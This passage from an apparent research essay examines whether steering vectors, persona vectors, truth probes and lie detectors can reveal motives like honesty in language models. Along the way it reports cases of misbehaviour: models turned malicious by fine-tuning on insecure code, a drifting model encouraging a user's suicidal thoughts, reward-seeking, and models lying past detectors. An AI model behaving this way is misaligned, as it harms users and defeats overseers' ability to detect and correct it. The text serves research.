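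One safeguard is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only after the network had been trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the network's own performance. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps but say they cannot justify it formally, and a linear map would miss anything a network represents nonlinearly. Testing the map on new material may be a better safeguard. When they trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. To check a claim about honesty, researchers could fit the map on questions about money, test it on medical questions, and repeat the whole search on an untrained network as a control.

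Even with strict limits on the map, incompatible explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched the network exhaustively and found 85 different subnetworks that each computed the function perfectly alone, with an average of 535.8 ways to read each one as a sequence of logical steps. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another, and choosing the simplest did not narrow them to one.

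A language model differs greatly from a network with a handful of neurons, and the number of explanations fell when the researchers trained a network on several tasks at once. But larger networks had more explanations, and Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why. They suggest requiring explanations to meet several independent criteria. They also consider a looser standard, accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network.

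That response works well for "exclusive or". The function has only four inputs, and if two accounts of the wiring predict the same output for all of them, an engineer can use whichever is more convenient. But honesty and approval-seeking may predict the same responses in every test conversation and different responses to someone whose approval depends on hearing something false.

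## Trait directions and what steering along them shows

Much research on the character of language models tests a single *trait direction* rather than a more complex algorithm. A trait direction is a direction in activation space associated with a trait such as kindness or flattery. When researchers steer a model along it, the answers often become noticeably kinder or more flattering. This change does not by itself show that the model has kindness as a motive or that the direction represents that motive.

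### How researchers make a trait direction

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, made a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. They began with a short description of altruistic answers and 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. For each dilemma, they collected answers under five instructions that called for altruism and five that called against it. Another model rated each answer for altruism from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept a pair only if the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored less. They then recorded Qwen's activations for each answer, averaged them over its tokens, and subtracted the average of one set from the average of the other:

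$$v = \bar{x}^{+} - \bar{x}^{-}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $\bar{x}^{+}$ is the average activation for the altruistic answers and $\bar{x}^{-}$ is the average for the others. To steer the model, researchers drop the instructions, give it an ordinary prompt, and add $\alpha v$ to the activation $x$ as the model writes.

This approach grew out of representation engineering. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed studying networks from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons and their connections. They divided the work into reading, which finds a direction for something like honesty, and control, which changes the activations along it. They also distinguished concepts from functions. To find a concept such as happiness, they asked a model how much of it a text contained. To find a function such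 as lying, they compared a run in which the model lied with one in which it did not. A model can judge how kind a text is without acting kindly, so the two methods could produce different directions for kindness.

Zou and colleagues also listed four kinds of evidence about a direction: activity along it goes with the trait (correlation), and changing that activity (manipulation), removing it (termination) or restoring it (recovery) affects the behaviour. They relied mainly on correlation and manipulation. Steering is a form of manipulation.

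### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated version of the recipe. A researcher supplies a trait's name and description, and the pipeline generates the opposing prompts and computes the direction. The project focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. It used two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The recipe needs little data. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed the same protocol with 100 answers per trait, from 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction.

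The researchers first used the vectors for monitoring. They wrote system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. Activity along the vector before the model answered predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait.

The researchers also trained models on data that produced bad traits. One model, trained on mathematics problems with wrong answers, became more evil and sycophantic and made up more facts. Subtracting the vectors after training reversed these changes but made the model less capable. Adding the vectors during training worked better, with little or no loss on MMLU, a common test of knowledge. This works because training changes the weights only as much as needed to fit the data. If the added vector already supplies the bad trait, training moves the weights less towards it, and the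 trait largely disappears when the researchers stop adding the vector.

Finally, the researchers used the vectors to predict the effects of training. They estimated how far each sample in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations, would push a model towards a trait. Models trained on the samples with the highest estimates showed more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and models trained on the samples with the lowest estimates typically showed less. This was true even after a language model had filtered out samples that openly displayed the trait. Requests for romantic role-play, for instance, activated the sycophancy vector.

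The experiment on training data is better evidence than steering that these directions play a role in the models' behavior, because the retrained models showed the traits without an added vector. But it is still evidence about behavior, and a model can flatter people without having flattery or anyone's approval as a goal, as Chalmers pointed out about an earlier sycophancy feature.

### The Assistant Axis

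Some directions correspond to a whole character rather than a single trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester, an oracle and a ghost. Each character gave 1,200 answers, responding to 240 questions under each of five instructions. The researchers averaged the activations for each character and looked for the axis along which these averages varied most.

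In all three models, this axis had consultants, reviewers and analysts towards one end and bards, ghosts and hermits towards the other. The models ordered the characters almost identically, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant was near the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an *Assistant Axis* as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the other characters.

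They then tracked the models' position on the axis through simulated conversations. The models stayed near the Assistant end while they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when a user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In one such conversation, a drifting Llama model began to encourage the user's suicidal thoughts.

To prevent drift, the researchers used *activation capping*. With $v$ as a unit vector along the axis and $\tau$ as the lowest position allowed, they changed the activation to

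$$x' = x - v \cdot \min(x \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the activation already lies at or above $\tau$, nothing happens. If it lies below, the formula adds just enough to bring it up to $\tau$. The researchers set $\tau$ near the typical value for ordinary assistant answers and capped 8 of 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. They tested the method on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play someone willing to help with harmful requests. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four benchmarks. (Anthropic's summary of the research gives a reduction of roughly 50%.)

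Capping changes the model less than ordinary steering, because it acts only when the model drifts and moves the activation only to a value the model often reaches without intervention. The result is good evidence that drift contributes to the harmful answers, but pulling a model back towards the Assistant could also suppress harm that had another cause.

Good behavior from a model steered toward the Assistant is not evidence of a motive to avoid harm. Lu and colleagues found that the "angel" and "demon" roles lay about equally far from the Assistant, yet models gave more harmful answers as the demon. The axis seems to track how far a model has departed from its usual role, and a model held in that role may behave well because the role rarely calls for anything else.

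### Adding a trait or finding one

A vector that makes a model kinder is not necessarily the source of the kindness the model already shows, as with the moral directions that Yu and colleagues tested.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, measured how strongly two open models showed 53 traits before and after steering. The largest gains were in hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, which the models largely don't show by default. Both models already scored at least 70 out of 100 on trustworthiness, empathy and humility about what one knows, and even the strongest steering added no more than ten points. Steering toward a trait is therefore least informative for the traits developers most hope their models have, and removing the trait's direction would reveal more about them.

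Even when steering works, it may not single out one direction. To a first approximation, adding $\alpha v$ changes the model's output scores by $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive the output is to each part of the activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that some changes $v_0$ leave the output alone, so that $J v_0 = 0$. Then

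$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

and infinitely many vectors have the same effect as $v$. Venkatesh and Kurapath also extracted vectors for five traits by two different methods. The two vectors for a trait were often nearly at right angles, and in one case pointed in partly opposite directions, but they had similar effects on the text. Vectors would also look equivalent if neither had much effect, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the algebra. The algebra holds only for small pushes.

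A direction might also strengthen whatever answer the model already favours. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector built to favour correct answers in a small Gemma model. It did so when the model already gave the correct answer a higher probability, but when the model favoured the wrong answer, the vector strengthened that instead. A supposed honesty direction that worked this way would look convincing on any set of questions that the model was already inclined to answer honestly.

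### Obedience and roles

The recipe starts with instructions, so a direction for kindness might partly represent obedience to an instruction to be kind. Subtraction removes some of this, because the answers in both sets obey an instruction, but it cannot remove the difference between being told to be kind and being told to be cruel. The two instructions also require different degrees of obedience, because a model that is usually kind can follow the first by behaving normally but must depart from its usual behavior to follow the second.

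Moskvoretskii and colleagues found evidence that obedience is not the whole explanation. They used versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B that had only been pretrained and had never learned to follow instructions. Instead of giving orders, they described a character called Alex and let the model continue the text. Directions extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining already worked, and they could also steer the finished chat model. Directions for evil also carried over between descriptions, dialogues and stories, with a clear effect in eight of the nine combinations.

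These results make it more plausible, though, that steering changes which character a model writes as without giving it that character's motives. A direction extracted from stories about Alex represents what Alex is like, so adding it may lead the model to write as someone like Alex would. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering changed a model's answers to a personality test, but the effect disappeared when the prompt described a character for the model to play. The vector seems to have influenced which character the model played only when the prompt didn't describe one.

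### Kind words and costly choices

Changing a model's role or style can affect what it says about itself without affecting what it does. Sun and Zhang looked at both. Steering Qwen along their altruism vector raised the amount it gave away in the Dictator Game from $15 to $55 out of $100. In another game, where the model decided how much to pay someone it had previously harmed, steering tripled the altruism ratings of its answers but raised the payment by only half.

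The forgiveness vector did worse, making the answers sound more forgiving but the choices less forgiving in several games. When deciding how much money to entrust to a player who had betrayed it, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious sum of around $30.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this gap more systematically. They built directions for risk-taking from several sources and added them to four small models. The models then either filled in questionnaires about themselves or played games in which turning over more cards, or pumping up a balloon further, increased both the possible reward and the risk of loss. The researchers counted an effect only if it was well outside the range that random directions produced. The table shows how many combinations of method,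 model and test met this standard.

| Source of the direction | Effect on choices | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person or personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices in the game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |

Directions made from descriptions, the usual source for persona vectors, changed what the models said about themselves but not what they chose. Directions made from instructions appeared to change both, but only 32% of their effect on choices remained after the researchers removed the parts that represented cues in the instructions, such as "as many cards as possible". Directions made from a model's own choices avoid the problem that the model may only be obeying an instruction, but they fail the test of generality, because a direction from one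 game kept only 7% of its effect in the other.

Kocielnik and colleagues combined two directions to make a model describe itself as cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

It is unclear why Sun and Zhang's altruism vector changed choices when the descriptions of risk-takers did not. Their model explained its decision in words, and a more generous explanation may have led to a more generous figure. Kocielnik and colleagues instead read the choice directly from the probabilities of the possible answers. Altruism may also have a broader representation than risk-taking. The vector that Zhang and colleagues made from the words "generous" and "selfish" affected both gifts and contributions to a shared pot in the Public Goods Game.

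### How hard the researchers push

When Sun and Zhang added three times the average difference between altruistic and selfish answers ($\alpha = 3$), their model gave $55. At higher values of $\alpha$, the model's reasons and choices stopped matching, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese. Lu and colleagues' models often turned to mystical, theatrical prose when pushed far from the Assistant. A model's behavior in such a state may be poor evidence of how it works in an ordinary conversation.

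Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering vectors with the natural change in activation that occurs when a model picks up a task from examples. One vector made a model put verbs into the past tense, and the other made a second model translate English into Spanish. To work well, the vectors had to be 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change, respectively. At natural length they had almost no effect. In one model, a vector for a different task worked slightly better than the intended one when stretched to the same length. Shih and colleagues chose these two cases because steering worked well in them. Vectors for traits may behave differently, but the same comparison is easy to run for a trait such as kindness.

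They also made a more meaningful edit, in a model they had trained to track a position through a series of moves and write down each position. They changed the model's internal representation of one position without changing the text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered position 80% and 91% of the time, against about 2% for control edits. When they changed the move, the result changed to match.

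A motive should combine with beliefs in a similar way. If steering gave a model a desire for the user's welfare, the model should warn the cryptocurrency buyer more firmly and reassure the frightened investor more. Steering along a direction for a kind style would probably make both answers gentler instead.

### Stronger evidence

Researchers can test whether a direction causes a model's ordinary kindness by removing it from unsteered runs and checking whether the model's choices become less kind. In Zou and colleagues' recovery test, they would then restore the direction to see whether the kindness returns. Removal can miss a cause if another part of the network takes over, but it does test behaviour the model shows without steering.

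The choices should also require the model to give up something that researchers know it pursues, such as a high score on a task, because it loses nothing by giving away a dollar in a prompt. Controls should include random directions of the same length and directions for plausible confounds, such as large numbers, polite wording and agreement with the user. If the politeness direction raised donations as much as the kindness direction, "kindness" would be a poor label for what the researchers had found.

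Predicting behaviour from a model's activations avoids the artificial changes that steering makes to them. Anthropic's monitoring experiment made such predictions, but its system prompts differed in how strongly they encouraged the trait, so the activations may only have reflected the instruction. A harder test would use activations from ordinary conversations, with no instruction about the trait, to predict which users the model will flatter. These predictions should be more accurate than those another language model makes from the text alone. Otherwise, the activations might only indicate the kind of conversation. Anthropic's work on training data partly meets this standard, because the vectors identified harmful samples that a language model had missed. But the vectors were used to predict how much a retrained model would flatter people, and such predictions could be accurate whether the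 flattery came from a habit or a motive.

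## One mechanism across many contexts

The test of generality, which requires the same state to work across contexts, rests on an argument in three steps:

1. An honest person is honest in situations that have little in common, such as filling in a tax form and judging a friend's poem.
2. A set of separate habits that produced the same conduct would need a separate mechanism for each habit.
3. So if one mechanism lies behind a model's honest answers in many unlike contexts, the model probably has a single motive for them.

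### Whether people would pass

In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave more than 10,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal. Children could change their answers while marking their own tests, inflate their scores in an athletic contest, or keep coins that came with a puzzle. A child's honesty in one kind of test correlated only weakly with their honesty in another (about 0.2). Hartshorne and May concluded that children mostly learn specific habits for specific situations.

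The philosopher John Doris drew on these results in *Lack of Character* (2002) to defend *situationism*. On this view, people have many narrow traits, such as honesty when marking their own tests, but few have traits that stay consistent across very different situations. If Doris is right, a researcher who expects one mechanism to keep a model honest in every context is expecting something most people lack.

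One reply is statistical. A single test is a noisy measure, as a single exam question is. If tests correlate with one another at $r$, then a total over $k$ of them should correlate with the total over $k$ similar tests at

$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.2$ and nine tests, $R$ is 0.69. The children therefore differed fairly stably in overall honesty, although Doris can answer that a child's total score is weak evidence of whether that child will cheat at athletics tomorrow. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan gives another reply, that the children may not have seen the situations as the experimenters did. A child who thinks she is allowed to take leftover coins can keep them and still be consistent by her own standards.

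The first premise holds in a weaker form, since other motives can sometimes outweigh a given motive. Two children with the same modest concern for honesty could behave differently because one cares more about athletics. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a weak common cause or a collection of habits is responsible, and examining the network's internals could help.

### Habits with shared parts

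The second premise is doubtful too, because separate habits can share a mechanism. Someone may have separate habits of checking restaurant bills and measuring ingredients carefully. A brain injury that destroyed his arithmetic would disrupt both, but arithmetic is not his motive for either. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, cite earlier findings of substantial overlap between the parts of a network that handle different tasks. A model's candour about pensions and its candour about poems could both depend on a part that detects when a user wants an opinion.

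Conversely, one motive could act through several mechanisms, perhaps one in conversation and another in code. How strongly a shared mechanism indicates a single motive therefore depends on what the shared part does. Most of the detailed evidence on this comes from models that began behaving badly.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples) using 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on eight selected questions. The same code had no such effect when the users in the examples said they needed it for a security class. The model seems to have learned less about code than about the kind of assistant that would secretly give flawed code to a user who trusted it. Researchers call it *emergent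 misalignment* when narrow training leads to broad misbehavior.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training to train models on graded answers. Because a score contains far less information than a written example, they suspect that this training drew on something the model already represented.

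To find it, they compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity on 44 test prompts had risen most, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. They named the strongest "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

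Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them villains. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a villain because that makes the bad advice more likely, and the model then takes on the villain's other behavior too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to the features that caused misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

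This is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than a feature's label or a change of tone would be. However, there isn't quite a single mechanism. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Models fine-tuned on different data had different mixtures of the ten features and different patterns of bad behaviour, and the code-trained model differed most from the others.

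### How far the sharing goes

Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) made a misalignment direction by comparing a misaligned model's bad and good answers, much as other researchers make trait directions. Removing it reduced that model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing the same direction eliminated 90% and 78% of the misalignment in models fine-tuned on other data. The paper also notes that all of these models were lightly modified versions of one released model, so the similar results may partly reflect their common starting point.

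Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, by how far each moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model and, as a control, did the same for random heads from the same layers.

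| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed at least as coherent, so the replacement had not broken the models. Next, the researchers copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another. This restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for bad answers over good ones. The heads therefore seem to have a similar function in all three models, though the generation and copying experiments used only nine prompts. In the medical model, most of the misalignment also remained after the replacement.

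All three datasets consist of advice, and the sharing looks much weaker outside advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In an Olmo model, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when the team rewrote a dataset from advice into code, or the reverse, while keeping its content.

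Li and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model gave less evil answers to prompts that the original model had represented as further from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73. The true relation for single prompts is probably weaker, since they averaged answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. When they instructed a model to be evil, distance made no difference. They conclude that fine-tuning does not switch the model to an evil persona. In this respect, the fine-tuned models resemble the people Doris describes more than someone who is evil in every situation. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found a related pattern, in which misalignment spread more evenly across subjects than across tasks such as tutoring and critique.

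The two sets of results can be partly reconciled. A direction computed from the average difference between good and bad answers mixes several things, including subject and style. If two such directions shared a component with 0.3 times the length of each, and the rest was unrelated, their cosine similarity would be only 0.09. The code-trained and advice-trained models could therefore share a persona feature even if their overall directions looked almost unrelated. A shared feature would not explain why removing one model's direction made another model worse, so some of the mechanism probably differs between formats.

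### Comparable evidence about good traits

There is much less evidence of this kind about good traits, and most of it concerns behaviour.

Wang and colleagues found that realignment also generalizes across contexts. Fine-tuning their misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code made it almost fully aligned again, and a similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5% of its answers misaligned. But the health advice did less to stop the model from writing insecure code, perhaps because it turned off the general misalignment and left the coding habit in place. A model can also become aligned again by losing a bad mechanism without gaining a good one.

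*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests that safe behaviour across many subjects depends on shared directions, which narrow fine-tuning damages. If so, emergent misalignment would be evidence of a shared mechanism for good conduct. One of OpenAI's results is hard to reconcile with this hypothesis. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training had less safe behaviour to lose, yet it became about as misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice as the ordinary version did.

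The refusal direction that Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 is probably the closest thing to a shared mechanism for good behaviour. Removing it made models comply with many kinds of harmful request. But adding it made them refuse harmless requests too, which suggests that the direction is a mechanism for refusing rather than a concern about harm.

An OpenAI team led by Jagadeesh (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train virtues such as truthfulness, and reported broad improvements. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment in *Beneficial Trait RL* with the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The model's behaviour improved in subjects outside the training data and held up better when prompts told it to play a bad character. Results on other models were much weaker. The researchers suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models and that newer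 models had less room to improve. Neither explanation involves motives, and the success on GPT-OSS-20B does not show whether one mechanism produced the improvements.

### Why training favours general strategies

A trait can become general for reasons unrelated to its moral worth. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes reinforcement learning as selection among patterns inside the network, which become stronger when the actions they promote earn reward. A trait can also spread by association. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

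$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for others, $w$ is the weight that training gives each answer, and the bars mark averages. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are warm, and these get a weight of 1.2 instead of 1 because they happen to be more accurate. The share of warm answers rises to about 23%, though nobody rewarded warmth. In the paper's simulation, a trait that never entered the reward became more common when it correlated positively with rewarded quality and less common when it correlated negatively.

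Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures which training pressures make a trait more common. One of its predictions is that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. (An environment is a kind of task together with its scoring.)

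An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, helps explain the prediction. If 10,000 training attempts are spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 attempts' worth of practice, but with 1,000 environments it gets only ten. In either case, a model can use all 10,000 attempts to practise working out what the grader rewards. In the toy model, reward-seeking then takes over if it gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the local skills do. The toy model treats the two kinds of skill as unrelated, which its author thinks is probably unrealistic. The outcome may also depend on where training starts, since in Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* strategies that are already strong tend to get stronger.

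Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that o3 deferred more to the grader as training progressed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find this effect in Olmo 3.

Honesty is also a strategy that works in many environments, and training could spread it in the same way. But when a grader scores a convenient falsehood above the truth, an honest model earns less reward than a reward-seeking one. Varied training with imperfect graders should therefore favour reward-seeking at least as much as honesty. Reward-seeking can also produce behaviour that looks good. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that considers cheating on a coding task, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and does the work properly. If the same reasoning produced the model's good behaviour in a hundred kinds of task, the model would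 have one general mechanism but the wrong motive. Finding a single mechanism across many contexts is therefore evidence against a collection of local habits, but it isn't evidence that the model is motivated by honesty rather than a desire for approval.

### A transfer test

To test the narrower claim that a mechanism is general, a researcher could find it in one context and predict what happens when she removes it in others. Suppose she finds a set of heads or features whose removal makes a model less candid about bad investments when it gives financial advice. She then keeps the components, the values that will replace them, and the measure of candour the same in every other context. If she adjusted any of these for each new context, she could find a different mechanism each time and give them all the same name.

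Before running the model in the other contexts, she writes down where candour should fall and where nothing should change. Given how misalignment spreads, medical advice alone would be too easy a test. She should also vary the task and format, for example by having the model review a weak poem or report that its code failed a test. Each context needs many cases, for the same reason that Hartshorne and May needed more than one test per child.

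She can measure the result by comparing the frozen mechanism with the best one she can find separately in the new context:

$$T = \frac{D_{\text{frozen}} - D_{\text{random}}}{D_{\text{local}} - D_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $D$ is the fall in candid answers after removing the frozen mechanism, the locally chosen one, or random components of the same number and kind. If, to use invented numbers, candid answers about poems fall by 32, 40 and 4 percentage points respectively, $T$ is 28/36, or about 0.78. She would also check that the model can still solve arithmetic problems and judge the poem's quality when the task doesn't test its candour. If it can't, she may have removed something that every answer depends on.

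Haseeb and Tahir came close to this design when they swapped heads between models and included random controls. But they compared three models on the same prompts, whereas the argument from generality concerns one model in different contexts.

A low $T$ would not prove that the model has no general motive, since a backup could take over in one context, or the motive could act through other components there. Intermediate results are also likely. For example, removing the mechanism might reduce candour about money, illness and poetry but leave the model's reports on its own code unchanged. The mechanism would then be broader than a habit of financial candour but narrower than honesty, much like the traits Doris attributes to people.

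## Internal evidence for honesty

The transfer test counts candid answers, but a candid answer can fall short of honesty in several ways. A model may represent what is true, say what it represents as true, and have no intention to mislead, but each of these can occur without the next. A model that meets all three conditions acts from honesty only if it does so because honesty matters to it.

A witness who saw a red light and testifies that it was green represents the truth but says something false. An actor who announces on stage that he has seen a ghost does the same, but he does not intend to mislead the audience, who know they are watching a play.

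Someone can also mislead with true statements alone. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) discusses the American case Bronston v. United States, in which an examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal Swiss account.

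Finally, a witness can tell the whole truth, with no wish to mislead anyone, only because he thinks the prosecutor has a recording.

### Finding what a model represents as true

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth inside a model without telling their probe which statements were true. They wrote each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's activations for both. From each set they subtracted its average, so that the probe could not simply read off the last word. The probe then assigned probabilities $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ to the two versions, and training minimised

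$$L = \big[p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\big]^{2} + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^{2}$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term rules out the trivial solution of assigning 0.5 to both.

The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to represent the right answer while giving the wrong one. (Most of the other models ignored the misleading examples.)

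In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used labelled statements and found that true and false ones separate along a direction in a model's activations. They also changed the activations and got the model to treat false statements as true and true statements as false, which is evidence that the model uses this information as well as representing it.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) objected that such probes may track something that merely correlates with truth. They trained probes on statements about animals, cities and other subjects. One probe classified 83% of a new set of scientific statements correctly, but only 41% of a set of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data brought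 accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53% and 60%. When they tried the method of Burns and colleagues on simple sentences and their negations, it did little better than chance, mostly because the probe had learned which sentences contained a negation.

They doubt that more data would fully solve this. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and on those statements "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks". Logical consistency doesn't separate these either. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$ of it,

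$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1$$

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can satisfy the consistency condition as well as a probe for truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, built cases in which unsupervised probes found some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. They expect future methods of this kind to have the same trouble telling what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

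One partial reply is that the probes were at fault for the failure on negations, since Lennart Bürger and colleagues later explained it by using two directions instead of one. Another is that representing truth can help a model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Separating true from false helped the model predict this text, and a truth direction emerged. This makes a truth representation more plausible, but in ordinary text a model could get some of the same benefit by tracking whether a statement comes from a kind of source that is usually reliable.

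Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, think both sides are right, because models have truth directions at every level of generality. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four, but did barely better than chance on answers the model had changed to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them, so there was a general direction that the narrower training had missed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) adds that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model recalls a fact, and fail when it has to work out intermediate results. A model usually has to work out whether a pension plan is too risky, rather than recall it.

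### Detecting lies

Features labelled "deception" were mostly inactive when a Gemma model lied in a game where players hide their loyalties. Probes trained on examples of lying detect lies better, at least when the lies resemble those examples.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research paired factual statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and trained a probe to tell the resulting activations apart. They reported that it caught at least 96% of lies in a role-playing test, with false alarms on 1% of honest answers. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found that the released code had set the alarm threshold from individual tokens instead of whole answers. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, it would raise about 14 false alarms for every lie it caught.

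Cooney and colleagues then compared lies that models told when prompted to lie with lies that the researchers had trained into them. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.5. The Apollo probe's median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. A probe that reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the models' written reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained lies, but the researchers had kept only lies that were evident from that reasoning.

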